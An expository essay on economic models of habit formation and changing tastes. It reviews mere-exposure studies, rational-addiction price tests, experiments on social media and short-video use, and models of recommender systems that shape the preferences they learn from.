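In the habit models, a person has to consume something before it changes her wants, but psychologists have found that seeing it can be enough. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, characters that looked Chinese and photographs of strangers' faces, some as many as 25 times. People generally gave more favourable ratings to the ones they had seen more often. Learning about quality doesn't explain this well, because a nonsense word has no hidden quality to discover.

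Montoya and colleagues pooled many experiments on repeated exposure in *A Re-examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (2017) and found that liking tends to rise over the first repetitions and later fall. The fall looks like satiation. A model in which a larger stock of past exposure always makes the next exposure more enjoyable can't produce this pattern. It needs an opposing effect that eventually becomes stronger, like the effect of body weight in Becker and Murphy's account of overeating.

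Most of these experiments used unfamiliar material and short sessions, and they measured ratings rather than purchases. They show that exposure can change liking, but not that the change lasts or is large enough to affect what people buy. The evidence on food is closer to everyday life. Atkin cites a survey of research by Birch, who found that children tend to fear new foods and lose this fear only after repeated chances to eat them.

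### The price test on cigarettes

Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that shoppers do not look ahead, and Atkin assumes in his main model that parents ignore how family meals will shape their children's tastes. Both assumptions fit the data reasonably well, but neither study was designed to test whether people foresee their habits.

Economists have mostly looked for foresight with the price test that Becker and Murphy proposed, in which planners cut back before an expected price rise. Becker, Grossman and Murphy applied it to cigarette sales in American states in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994). In outline, they estimated the equation

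C_t = a·C_{t−1} + b·C_{t+1} − c·P_t

where C_t is the number of cigarettes sold per person in year t and P_t is their price. If a is positive, people who smoked more last year smoke more now, as any habit model predicts. If b is also positive, people smoke more now when they are going to smoke more next year, as planners would. For myopic smokers b should be zero.

Next year's smoking also depends on this year's, so a correlation between the two would not prove that smokers look ahead. Becker, Grossman and Murphy therefore used past and future prices to predict smoking in the years before and after. If next year's price is related to this year's smoking, smokers probably expected that price. They found that both a and b were positive and concluded that smokers look ahead.

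In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same kind of test to foods and found that milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive. Hardly anyone believes that people plan their milk drinking around a future craving, so the test is probably flawed.

One problem is that consumption across a whole population changes slowly. Suppose neither habit nor foresight affects milk sales, but 90% of any departure from the average carries over to the next year and the rest of the change is random. A simple regression of this year's sales on last year's and next year's would then give each a weight of about 0.5. (If the fraction that carries over is r, each weight is r/(1 + r²).) Here b is positive only because next year's sales contain information about this year's.

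Using prices to predict consumption should remove this problem, but only if prices move for reasons unrelated to demand. If milk becomes more expensive partly because people want more of it, prices reflect the same drift, and the problem remains. Auld and Grootendorst simulated such cases and found that even a small effect of demand on prices was likely to produce false evidence of rational addiction. Strong persistence in consumption and some common statistical choices also made false evidence likely.

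Their result shows that a positive b in total sales is weak evidence of foresight, since milk would pass the same test. This makes the earlier cigarette results much weaker evidence that people look ahead, but it doesn't show that smokers are myopic. Economists have since tried a simpler equation that leaves out next year's consumption. With it, milk drinking looks like a habit without foresight, while smoking still fits rational addiction. This gives some support to the original conclusion about smokers, provided the new equation is the right one.

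Records of individual households avoid some of the problems with totals but have others. Auer examined purchases of breakfast cereal and found that some households' choices looked more consistent once she allowed for habits in attributes such as sugar. But the model without habits is a special case of the model with them, so adding habits could hardly have made the fit worse. Auer also notes that stockpiling can make purchases in one period depend on purchases in another, even without habits.

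Cigarette sales can also reflect stockpiling, because smokers may buy extra packs before a tax rise while smoking less. Taxes announced in advance are still a better test of foresight than year-to-year changes in total sales, because researchers know when smokers could first have learned of the higher price. Gruber and Koszegi found that smoking fell after legislators had passed a tax rise but before it took effect. This is evidence of foresight, though it doesn't rule out present bias.

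### Asking people what they expect

Acland and Levy measured foresight more directly by asking people to predict their own gym visits and to say how much they would pay for a coupon that paid a few dollars for every visit in a particular week. A coupon that pays $3 a visit should be worth about $6 to someone who expects to go twice. Before the month of paid visits, people predicted between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many later visits as they made. After that month, they still predicted two to four times too many. Acland and Levy interpret this as evidence that people were partly unaware of their own present bias.

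To find out whether people foresaw the habit itself, Acland and Levy compared how the groups' predictions changed. Everyone predicted fewer visits as the semester went on. If people in the paid group had known that a month of visits would leave them with a habit, they would have allowed for it in their first predictions, which should then have fallen as much as everyone else's. Their predictions fell by 0.42 fewer visits a week. People seem to have learned about the habit only by acquiring it. Economists call this projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present ones. The evidence is limited, because the difference appeared only in predictions for weeks without a coupon.

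The handwashing experiment, by contrast, offers some evidence that people plan ahead. Hussam and colleagues told some households in advance that the returns to daily handwashing would change. Households that expected future monitoring washed their hands more before it began, as they would if they knew that practice now would make washing easier later. Hussam and colleagues conclude that people are rational about this habit, but the advance notice may also have reminded households to wash, which would require no foresight. Even if the households did plan ahead, researchers had told them what would change, and a shopper choosing between two brands of coffee rarely gets such notice.

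## Does the addiction model fit feeds and short videos?

A habit model describes the time people spend on social media fairly well over a period of weeks. The best evidence is an experiment in which researchers paid people to use their phones less. Researchers have also fitted a version of Becker and Murphy's model to short-video viewing records, but the result depends heavily on how they measured enjoyment and provides little evidence about lasting tastes.

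### Payments and self-set limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) define addiction as a habit combined with a self-control problem, following Gruber and Koszegi. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

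A randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They learned of the payments three weeks before they began, so the experiment includes the price test that Becker and Murphy proposed. The payments changed use by the following amounts, compared with participants who weren't offered payment.

| Three-week period | Change in use, minutes a day |
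|---|---|
| Payments announced but not yet in effect | −5 |
| Payments in effect | −56 |
| First three weeks afterwards | −19 |
| Next three weeks | −12 |

The last two rows are the evidence of habit. For every minute people gave up during the payments, they gave up 0.34 minutes in the next three weeks and 0.21 in the three weeks after that. In the model Allcott and colleagues fitted, about 64% of the effect remains from one three-week period to the next, so it halves roughly every five weeks. If it kept fading at that rate, each minute given up would lead to almost one more minute given up later. The jazz listener with w = 0.25 had a habit of about this strength.

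A second, independent random draw gave 60% of participants the option of setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day. Once a person reached it, the app closed, and most participants either had to wait before extending it or could not extend it at all. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 89% set at least one that was strict enough to matter, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

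Becker and Murphy's consistent planner would have no use for such a tool, so the limits measure self-control problems, while the payments measure habit.

### How much use comes from self-control problems?

Allcott and colleagues express temptation as a dollar amount, γ. In the moment, a person acts as if an hour on these apps were worth γ more than she would have judged beforehand. Payments of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, and the limits cut it by 24 minutes in their first three weeks. Judging by the response to the payments, a price of about $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect as the limits, so γ is about $1.09.

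Removing this temptation would reduce use by 24 minutes a day at first. The reduction would eventually reach 48 minutes a day as people lost some of the habit their extra use had built up. Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied.

The experiment supports the first 24 minutes much better than the second 24. The model predicts that habit would amplify the effect of the limits, increasing the reduction from 24 minutes a day to about 41 in the last three weeks. Instead, the reduction shrank to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. The estimate of 31% could also be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation. Most alternative assumptions they tried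 gave a larger figure.

People spent about half of the time they saved through the limits on other phone apps, whereas the payments caused no detectable shift to other apps. Someone who sets a limit on Facebook may therefore watch something else.

The experiment also can't show whether years of use leave people better or worse off. In the jazz example's terms, it measures w but not h, the harm that the stock does. During the payments, people reported concentrating better, but their happiness, anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

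### People foresee the habit but hardly act on it

Unlike the gym-goers in Acland and Levy's experiment, the phone users foresaw how their habits would change. Before the payments began, they predicted that the money would reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56. When the payments started, they correctly predicted that part of the reduction would last.

But they hardly prepared for it. With full foresight, the model predicts a cut of 16 minutes a day in the three weeks before the payments began. The actual cut was 5 minutes, and only 2 minutes in the second half of that period, although someone planning ahead would have cut most near the end. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about the habit but behave almost as if they didn't.

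People were less accurate about temptation. Those offered neither payments nor limits repeatedly underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the survey had just told them how much they had used the apps recently. By the model's estimates, they recognised about three-quarters of their temptation.

This fits a model of habit with some present bias better than Becker and Murphy's fully rational one, but it doesn't show what the stock consists of. Allcott and colleagues note that the lasting reduction could come from something people learn and later forget, or from online friendships that weaken with neglect. A recommender with fewer recent clicks to learn from might also choose less appealing posts. Only some of these are changes in taste. The study recorded how long people used each app but not what they looked at, so it can't show whether anyone came to prefer one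 kind of post to another.

### What later studies add

In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief also warns that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, and that the surveys guided people through setting their limits. Limits that people had to find for themselves would probably have had less effect. *Self-control and Uninstallment*, an entry in a public trial registry, describes a much larger trial with 10 million users of a Chinese video platform. It tests alarms that appear after a randomly varied amount of viewing.

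An experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, is harder to explain by habit. According to *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some participants to stop using the app for four weeks and others to keep using it without personalised recommendations. Afterwards, those who had stopped used the app about as much as the comparison group, while those who had gone without personalisation used it less. If the habit stock depended only on time spent, four weeks away should have reduced it more than four weeks of less personalised viewing.

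The data the recommender had on each user may explain some of the difference. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, which appears to be the registration of the same experiment, states that participants switched off personalisation by logging out of their accounts. The recommender may therefore have had less suitable data when they logged back in. Participants may also have learned that they could manage with a duller feed, and they reported a more negative attitude to Douyin. Either explanation would account for less viewing later, even if no habit had faded.

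Temptation can also build up within a single sitting. The economist Renjie Bao, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), studied an American platform that sells dramas in one-minute episodes. The price per episode depended on how much credit a viewer bought at once, so the size of the purchase suggested how much the viewer planned to watch. Paying users watched 82.1% more than they had intended. In Bao's fitted model, temptation lasted 11.2 minutes on average, much longer than an episode, so each new episode could renew it before it faded.

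This estimate may help in designing limits. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned how long people had to wait before extending their limits, with waits including two, five and twenty minutes, and are now analysing the results. If temptation on social media lasts as long as it does in these dramas, two minutes may be too short for people to return to their original plan.

### Fitting the habit equation to viewing logs

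Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, looked for addiction in records that video platforms already keep. One of their datasets contains about a million views by 10,000 volunteers on a mobile video platform. The other comes from the Chinese platform Kuaishou, where 1,411 users saw nearly all of 3,327 videos. The researchers divided each person's viewing into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than an hour.

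They then had to find something in the logs to represent each part of the habit model.

| In the habit model | In the viewing logs |
|---|---|
| Consumption, C | log₁₀(1 + t), where t is the number of seconds spent on the current video |
| Habit stock, S | A weighted sum of C for earlier videos in the same session |
| Utility | The predicted probability of a click, plus the share of the video watched |

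They fitted the equation

utility = a·C − ½·b·C² + w·C·S

which is the jazz listener's formula with a and b free to vary. The coefficient w was positive in both datasets, and they interpret this as evidence of addiction. They also report that addiction lasts for an average of 6.7 minutes in the first dataset and 4.9 in the second, after which people tire and eventually stop watching.

For comparison, they applied the method to records of shopping advertisements on the e-commerce site Taobao and found almost no addiction. On a service that mixed text and video, the rising phase lasted about 30 seconds for text and two to three minutes for video. These results seem to fit the common impression that short videos are unusually hard to stop watching, but the study has serious problems in how it measured utility, the stock and the peak.

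### Watch time on both sides

Watch time appears on both sides of the equation, because the measure of utility includes the share of the video watched. Someone who leaves a one-minute video after 9 seconds gets a completion score of 0.15, and someone who stays to the end gets 1. In the equation, the second person counts as having enjoyed the video more because she consumed more of it, but the completion score and consumption both measure how much she watched. Even if a viewer stopped each video at random, her measured utility would rise with her consumption.

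The mix of video lengths could also produce the later fall, even if viewers don't grow tired of anything. A person can spend 200 seconds only on a fairly long video, unless she replays a short one, and long videos are harder to finish. Watching all of a 20-second video gives a completion score of 1, while watching 200 seconds of a ten-minute video gives 0.33.

The positive w has a similar problem. Suppose one viewer always watches to the end and another always leaves early, and neither is affected by what they watched before. Both now spend 20 seconds on a video. The first finishes a 20-second video and scores 1, while the second leaves a one-minute video and scores 0.33. The first viewer also has the larger stock, because she spent longer on the earlier videos. A regression that pools the two would find that a larger stock goes with higher utility and give a positive w, although neither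 has a habit. Xu and colleagues also fit the equation to each user separately, which removes fixed differences between people but not differences between one person's sessions, such as a relaxed evening and a hurried lunch break.

Auer's test can reject a habit model, but a regression like this one always produces values for a, b and w. Researchers need a separate measure of addiction to learn whether a positive w reflects it. Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues used a standardised questionnaire for this in *Can't Stop Scrolling*.

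### Which videos count towards the stock?

The standard rule for the stock gives recent consumption the most weight, but the formula that Xu and colleagues print gives it the least. It multiplies the consumption of the j-th video in a session by (1 − σ)^j, where σ is the rate of fading, which they set at 0.9. The table shows how much each of the first five videos would then contribute to the stock when the sixth begins.

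| Earlier video | Weight under the standard rule | Weight in the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Fifth (most recent) | 1 | 0.00001 |

With the printed weights, the stock hardly changes after the first few videos and mostly reflects how long the person watched the first one. The coefficient w would then show whether sessions with a long first view also have high scores later, which could happen just because the person has time to spare.

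The exponent may be a misprint, and the calculation may have used the standard rule. But with σ = 0.9, the standard stock would lose 90% of its value with every video, so it would be little more than a record of the previous video. The stock behind grocery brands, by contrast, lasts for decades.

### What peaks at 6.7 minutes?

The reported durations come from the ratio a/b, which is the value of C where the fitted curve peaks if the stock is zero. C is the logarithm of the time spent on one video, so the peak applies to a single video, not the whole session. A peak at 6.7 minutes, or roughly 400 seconds, corresponds to a/b of about 2.6. Many short videos end well before this supposed peak, including the two in the paper's own example, which last 72 and 198 seconds.

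The equation would need another term to describe a person who tires as the session goes on. When w is positive, a larger stock always makes more watching worthwhile, and only the time spent on the current video counteracts this.

Xu and colleagues find support for their estimate in a study at the Arab Open University, where students watched video lectures for an average of 5.63 minutes per view. Xu and colleagues also report that a/b barely changes when they vary σ, which they take as a sign that the method is robust. But we would expect the same result if a/b depended mainly on the current video and had little to do with the stock.

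The comparison with shopping is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The Taobao data record which advertisements people saw and clicked over eight days. Advertisements in such a log have no running time to complete, and Xu and colleagues don't explain what they used instead of watch time and completion. The line for shopping may be flat because the measure was different, not because the two activities differ in how habit-forming they are.

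They also conclude that young people are more prone to addiction. They report that 35.9% of "addictive users", those with a positive w, were aged 18 to 35, against 34.1% aged 36 to 55 and 30.0% who were older. The figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be each group's share of addictive users. To tell which group is most at risk, we would also need the number of people in each age group.

### Would more variety help?

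Xu and colleagues used the fitted equation to train a language model to simulate a viewer. Given a person's recent viewing history, the model predicts how long they will watch the next video. It predicted watch times somewhat better than models trained with the other methods the researchers tried.

The researchers then reordered the videos from recorded sessions to spread attention across categories, which moved less popular videos nearer the top. The simulator predicted how long people would watch each video in the new order, and they fitted the addiction equation to its predictions. The peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 minutes, and w became negative. They conclude that more varied recommendations can reduce addiction.

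No person watched the rearranged videos, so the result depends on the simulator. The simulator learned from rewards based on the same addiction equation that the researchers later used to measure success. Its accuracy on real sessions doesn't show that it can predict how people would respond to a different order. The rearrangement also changed popularity, not just variety, so if real people did watch less, it might be because they found the less popular videos dull.

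The idea is still worth testing on people. If viewers satiate, variety should keep them interested for longer, and Xu and colleagues suggest that similarity is a main cause of fatigue. They add that a platform could use the simulator to schedule videos so that adult users don't tire and leave. The simulator could therefore be used to shorten viewing or to prolong it.

### Momentum and lasting taste

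Even if the model fit the data without these problems, that could show at most momentum within a session, meaning that watching one video makes a person more likely to keep watching. This momentum can matter a lot, as Bao's estimate of unplanned viewing suggests, but it doesn't require a lasting change in taste. The jazz listener might watch an hour of concert clips on Monday because each clip led to the next, and on Tuesday choose the same records from a neutral menu as she would have chosen on Sunday.

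The model that Xu and colleagues fitted can't detect such a lasting change. Its stock returns to zero after any break of more than an hour, so in the model, Monday's viewing can't affect Tuesday's. The stock also counts seconds of viewing regardless of content, so a person whose interests moved from jazz to football over a year would look unchanged if her viewing times stayed the same.

To test for momentum, researchers could interrupt some sessions at random and see whether the interrupted users watch less in the following hour than users who could continue. To test for a lasting change in taste, they would need to vary what people watch for a month, wait several weeks, and then compare their choices from a neutral menu.

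## What happens when a recommender learns from tastes it helped to form?

In the habit models, a person's past consumption shapes what she wants, but she still decides what to consume next. On a streaming service the recommender does much of the choosing, and it chooses by using her earlier responses. If listening changes her taste, the two processes form a loop:

1. The recommender shows her an item.
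2. She plays it, skips it or rates it.
3. Her taste moves a little.
4. The company retrains the recommender on her response.
5. The recommender uses its new estimate of her taste to pick the next item.

Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally, at 0.5 each on a scale from 0 to 1. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) The recommender's estimate for jazz is slightly too high, at 0.52, so it recommends jazz. Each recommendation moves her liking for jazz a tenth of the way to 1 and her liking for folk a tenth of the way to 0. After one recommendation she is at 0.55 and 0.45, and after ten she is at 0.83 and 0.17. The data now correctly show that she prefers jazz. If the original error had favoured folk, they would show just as clearly that she prefers folk. We therefore can't tell from the recommender's accuracy after ten rounds whether it detected an existing preference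 or created one.

Interests change for many reasons, so it makes sense for companies to rely on recent data, but this also gives more weight to behaviour that the recommender has influenced. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) reports that on Netflix, recent viewing gradually outweighs the preferences people enter when they create a profile. Those initial preferences are the only ones that the service's own recommendations can't have affected.

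The loop can also work by changing what people believe about goods, without changing their tastes. In Della Lena and colleagues' model, a provider can design bundles so that a pleasant surprise raises a person's estimate of the goods the provider wants to promote.

### Five rules for how taste moves

Most formal models of the loop assume that taste itself changes, and they differ mainly in the third step. Under one simple rule, a person's interest in an item rises when she clicks on it and falls when she doesn't. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) ask when interests that respond to recommendations drift without limit.

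Let x be a listener's interest in an item, and let the chance that she clicks on it be 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 50% when x is zero. Each time she sees the item, x rises by 0.1 if she clicks and falls by 0.1 if she doesn't. At x = 1 she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by 0.046 on average. At x = 3 she clicks 95% of the time, and the average rise is 0.09. Nothing in the rule slows the increase. An interest that starts below zero tends to fall in the same way.

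Jiang and colleagues distinguish this drift in the user's interests from a narrowing of what the system shows her, which can happen even if her interests stay the same. To slow the process, they suggest that recommenders keep exploring at random and adding new items to the pool.

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object to models with unlimited drift because nobody's interest in one kind of content grows for ever. In the example, unlimited growth in x need not mean unlimited growth in interest, since x has no natural unit and the click rate can't pass 100%. But the model still predicts that she will end up clicking on the item practically every time she sees it, which Curmei and colleagues also consider unlikely.

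Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, keep the strength of taste fixed and let only its direction change. They represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of length one. She likes an item if the angle between its arrow and hers is less than 90 degrees, and dislikes it if the angle is greater. After she consumes an item v, her taste p becomes

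p + η·(p · v)·v

shortened or lengthened back to one. Here p · v measures how much she likes the item and η is the strength of the effect. With η = 0.5, an item 60 degrees from her taste pulls it to within 49 degrees, and a second showing pulls it to within 38. An item at 120 degrees, which she dislikes, pushes her taste away to 131.

Under this rule, she soon loves anything she liked a little at the start, if the recommender keeps showing it. Dean and Morgenstern find that pleasing her is therefore almost trivially easy, since many simple algorithms do nearly as well as the best possible one. They are more interested in whether a recommender can leave her taste unchanged. It can, by mixing items whose sideways pulls cancel out, such as one 30 degrees to the left of her taste and another 30 degrees to the right.

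Curmei and colleagues compare three other rules, which they take from psychological research:

- Under mere exposure, taste π moves a fixed fraction γ of the way towards whatever item v the recommender shows, so that π becomes π + γ(v − π). It makes no difference whether she liked the item.
- Under operant conditioning, taste moves towards an item that was better than she expected and away from one that was worse. What she expects is an average of her past ratings, with recent ones counting most.
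- Under hedonic adaptation, taste drifts back to a personal baseline regardless of what the recommender shows.

The first jazz example used the mere exposure rule, which closely resembles the rule for a habit stock because a fraction of the old taste fades each time and the latest item replaces that fraction.

Curmei and colleagues simulated a user and a recommender with 1,000 items to see how the rules behave. Under mere exposure, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest estimated rating drew the user's taste to a single item. One that picked at random kept the user's taste near the middle. With recommenders that usually but not always favoured high ratings, the user's taste kept moving among the items.

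Under operant conditioning, always recommending the top item produced cycles in the user's taste. The first good recommendation pleases her, so her taste moves towards it and she enjoys it even more the next time. Once her expectations catch up, a small disappointment pushes her taste away from the item, so she enjoys it less and is disappointed again, until she loses interest in everything. When her expectations fall far enough, something else can surprise her and the cycle starts again. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological research they reviewed. The conditioning rule may be wrong, or psychologists may never have studied people under this kind of repeated stimulus.

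Much the same patterns also appeared when the recommender had direct access to the user's true taste. They therefore come from the rule for how taste changes, and better estimates of taste wouldn't remove them.

Curmei and colleagues prove that any mixture of their three rules keeps tastes within bounds. Tastes can still become narrow, as when mere exposure leaves a listener with a single favourite. Hedonic adaptation limits this narrowing. In the jazz example, if adaptation is as strong as mere exposure, liking for jazz levels off at 0.75 instead of approaching 1, and returns to 0.5 after the recommendations stop.

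The rules differ most for items a person initially doesn't like. The table shows what happens when a recommender plays only jazz to a listener who mildly dislikes it.

| Rule for how taste moves | Her liking for jazz |
|---|---|
| Clicks raise interest and skips lower it | Usually falls without limit |
| Liked items attract and disliked items repel | Falls until she likes jazz as little as possible |
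| Mere exposure | Rises until jazz is her favourite |
| Operant conditioning | Depends on whether jazz is better or worse than she expected |
| Hedonic adaptation | Stays at her baseline or returns to it |

Whether recommenders make tastes more extreme depends heavily on which of these rules describes people. Curmei and colleagues did not fit their rules to data from a working recommender. They also treated seeing an item and consuming it as the same thing, although a listener who skips a song after two seconds may not react like one who hears all of it.

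### When the user picks from a menu

The users in these models consume whatever the recommender selects, whereas most real services offer several things at once. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, let the recommender offer a menu of k items from a catalogue of n. The user's memory records what share of her past choices went to each item. Her memory determines a score for every item, and she picks item i from the menu with probability

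score of i ÷ sum of the scores of all items on the menu

Suppose a genre's score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of a listener's past choices, and she picks between genres in proportion to their scores. If 80% of her past choices were jazz and 20% were folk, jazz scores 0.82 and folk 0.28, so she picks jazz over folk 75% of the time. If the recommender instead pairs jazz with a genre she has never chosen, she picks jazz 89% of the time. The recommender can influence her choice a good deal by choosing what to offer alongside jazz, but it can't determine what she picks.

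A user's choices alter what a recommender can achieve later. Agarwal and Brown prove that no recommender can always keep up with the best fixed plan for choosing menus, even when it is given the exact rule for how her history changes her preferences. The best plan may require an irreversible commitment early on, before the recommender can predict which items will be profitable.

Agarwal and Brown therefore compare the recommender with a more modest standard: the mixes of items it could bring about from any user history. If every item keeps a high enough minimum score, all sufficiently varied mixes come close to meeting this standard. Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for variety that a profit-seeking platform could accept, because varied recommendations avoid leading the user into histories from which the platform would struggle to bring her back.

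Their algorithm first guides the user through a range of fairly even histories to learn how her preferences work, then chooses menus to earn reward. Its total shortfall against the best varied mix grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round is about 0.1 over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over 100 million.

The algorithm keeps histories close to even because a long history takes many plays to change. Suppose nine of a listener's first ten plays were jazz, and the recommender needs to find out how she chooses when only a tenth of her plays are jazz. She would have to play 80 non-jazz records to reach that point, then 720 jazz records to get back to nine-tenths jazz. Agarwal and Brown show that, for this reason, learning preferences from widely separated histories can take exponentially many rounds.

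This difficulty comes from the assumption that people never forget. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, let old choices fade, as they do in a habit stock. If each choice counts 0.99 times as much as the one after it, roughly the last 100 choices dominate. They prove that when memory fades and liking rises more or less in proportion to familiarity, a recommender can do nearly as well as the best of almost all mixes, including very lopsided ones. It can build up a liking for an item by offering it often, and an early mistake wears off. Fading memory thus weakens their earlier argument for variety, because a lopsided history is no longer a trap for the platform. (The platform may still have other reasons to avoid one.)

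In both of Agarwal and Brown's models, the catalogue stays the same. A generative model, which produces new text or images instead of choosing existing ones, can lose part of its range when its developers retrain it on its own output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a system trained entirely on outputs that its users selected, while those users' preferences also change. The system can end up at any possible item, with the model producing only that item and the users' preferences matching its features. If the model and its users both start with a strong enough bias towards one item, the share of everything else shrinks geometrically, for example from 20% to 10% to 5%. The exception is when two items have exactly the same features, because nothing then favours one over the other. The result assumes that developers add no new human-made data,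 which would keep other items from disappearing.

### Enjoyment that rises and then falls

None of these rules allows for a person who warms to a style and later tires of it just from hearing it so often. Samsun Knight, a marketing scholar at the University of Toronto, includes this pattern in a theoretical model in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste". His summary of the article, *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, starts from Becker and Murphy's beneficial addictions, in which past exposure raises enjoyment. In Knight's model, exposure raises enjoyment only up to a point, after which further exposure makes the style stale.

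A simple curve with this shape is

enjoyment = quality × 4f(1 − f)

where f is familiarity, from 0 to 1. (The formula is an illustration and not Knight's own equation.) Enjoyment equals quality when f is 0.5 and falls to zero at either end. Suppose item A has a quality of 1 and item B a quality of 0.4. If the recommender has overplayed A until its familiarity is 0.9, A yields an enjoyment of 0.36. B, with a familiarity of 0.5, yields 0.40. A recommender that ranks items by how much people currently enjoy them will put the better item below the worse one.

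Engagement therefore reflects both quality and familiarity. A listener may skip a song because it is bad, because she hasn't heard enough of its style, or because she has heard too much of it. Knight describes two errors that recommenders make as a result.

#### A test that ends too soon

The first problem is a short evaluation window. Suppose a third item, C, has a quality of 1 but a familiarity of 0.05. Each month of recommendations closes 5% of the gap between its familiarity and 1, so enjoyment of C over the first four months is 0.19, 0.35, 0.49 and 0.60. A familiar rival would give a steady 0.40 a month. After three months, total enjoyment is 1.03 for C and would have been 1.20 for the rival, so C would lose a three-month test. After four months C is ahead, by 1.64 to 1.60, and by the fourteenth month it gives nearly 1 a month.

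Even with the whole curve programmed in, the recommender would mistakenly drop C if its engineers set it to count only the next three months. Knight argues that platforms are in this position because their tests usually last weeks or months, while people take years or decades to develop a taste for a genre and then tire of it.

The conclusion depends on that difference in speed. If each month of recommendations closed half the gap instead of 5% of it, C would yield almost 1 in its second month, and a two-month test would be long enough. The evidence on ordinary goods doesn't settle how fast familiarity with music builds up.

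Knight's main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the top-selling music in America. He suggests that a recommender would have recommended some early hip-hop to fans of disco and funk, then stopped promoting it because engagement was low. But by his account radio stations also avoided hip-hop for years, and the genre grew anyway because people heard it elsewhere. The example therefore works only if the recommender controls nearly all the music people hear, as Knight asks his readers to imagine. A listener whose friends play her new records can get used to an unfamiliar genre without the recommender.

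#### A wrong model that predicts well

The second problem arises when a recommender treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality and ignores its own part in making items familiar. Suppose that familiarity builds up three times as fast when the recommender plays an item as it fades when the recommender plays something else. If an item gets a share s of all plays, its familiarity settles at

f = 3s/(1 + 2s)

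When A gets three-quarters of the plays and B gets the rest, A's familiarity settles at 0.9 and B's at 0.5. As in the first example, A then yields 0.36 and B yields 0.40, so the recommender shifts some plays from A to B. A recovers slightly because it is played less, and B becomes a little stale. The shares stop moving when A gets about 73% of the plays, because both items then yield 0.40.

The recommender now estimates the quality of each item at 0.40, and every further play fits that estimate. The estimate is correct for B but far too low for A, whose quality is 1. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which a system's wrong beliefs keep matching the data because its own actions produce that data. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar outcome in Knight's model called straddling, in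 which the recommender alternates between a good item it has worn out and a poor one it shows just often enough to confirm that it is poor.

The listener would be better off with an even split, where A would yield 0.75 and B 0.30, for an average of about 0.53. But the recommender won't keep the split even, because A would look far better than B and so would get more plays.

Such errors can last without anyone at the company noticing. *Which misspecifications persist*, a paper in economic theory, shows that people drop a wrong model only when a rival explains the data better, and that in a self-confirming equilibrium no rival does. An engineer who fitted a model that includes familiarity to the settled data would find that it also predicts 0.40 for both items. To tell the two models apart, she would have to stop playing A for a while and then play it again.

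Unfamiliar items can stop being recommended in the same way. If the recommender tries C briefly, gets a poor response and estimates its quality as low, it is unlikely to try C again. According to Dolan, the exploration rate of Knight's mistaken recommender eventually falls to zero. Knight adds that a larger catalogue worsens the problem, because the recommender can rotate among a few familiar items while many good ones remain undiscovered.

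Knight offers superhero films as a possible example. In 2025, for the first time since 2011, no superhero film earned more than $700 million worldwide, and he suggests that audiences had grown tired of a formula whose earlier success had justified making more such films. Box-office totals can't show whether the cause was this fatigue, worse films or stronger competition.

### When prediction errors help

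Knight finds that a less accurate recommender can leave people better off. In the example, suppose random prediction errors sometimes make the recommender pick the item with the lower estimate, so that A gets 60% of the plays instead of 73%. Each play of A then yields 0.60 and each play of B yields 0.36. The average rises from 0.40 to 0.50 because A is played less often.

Errors can also give an unfamiliar item enough chance exposure for people to start enjoying it. Dolan reports that Knight checked his results with 1,000 simulated trials of the model, and that errors helped more when there were three or more items. But too many errors lower enjoyment. If the catalogue in the example also held ten worthless items and the recommender chose among all twelve at random, average enjoyment would be only 0.08. Knight likewise finds that, overall, welfare rises and then falls as predictions become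 noisier.

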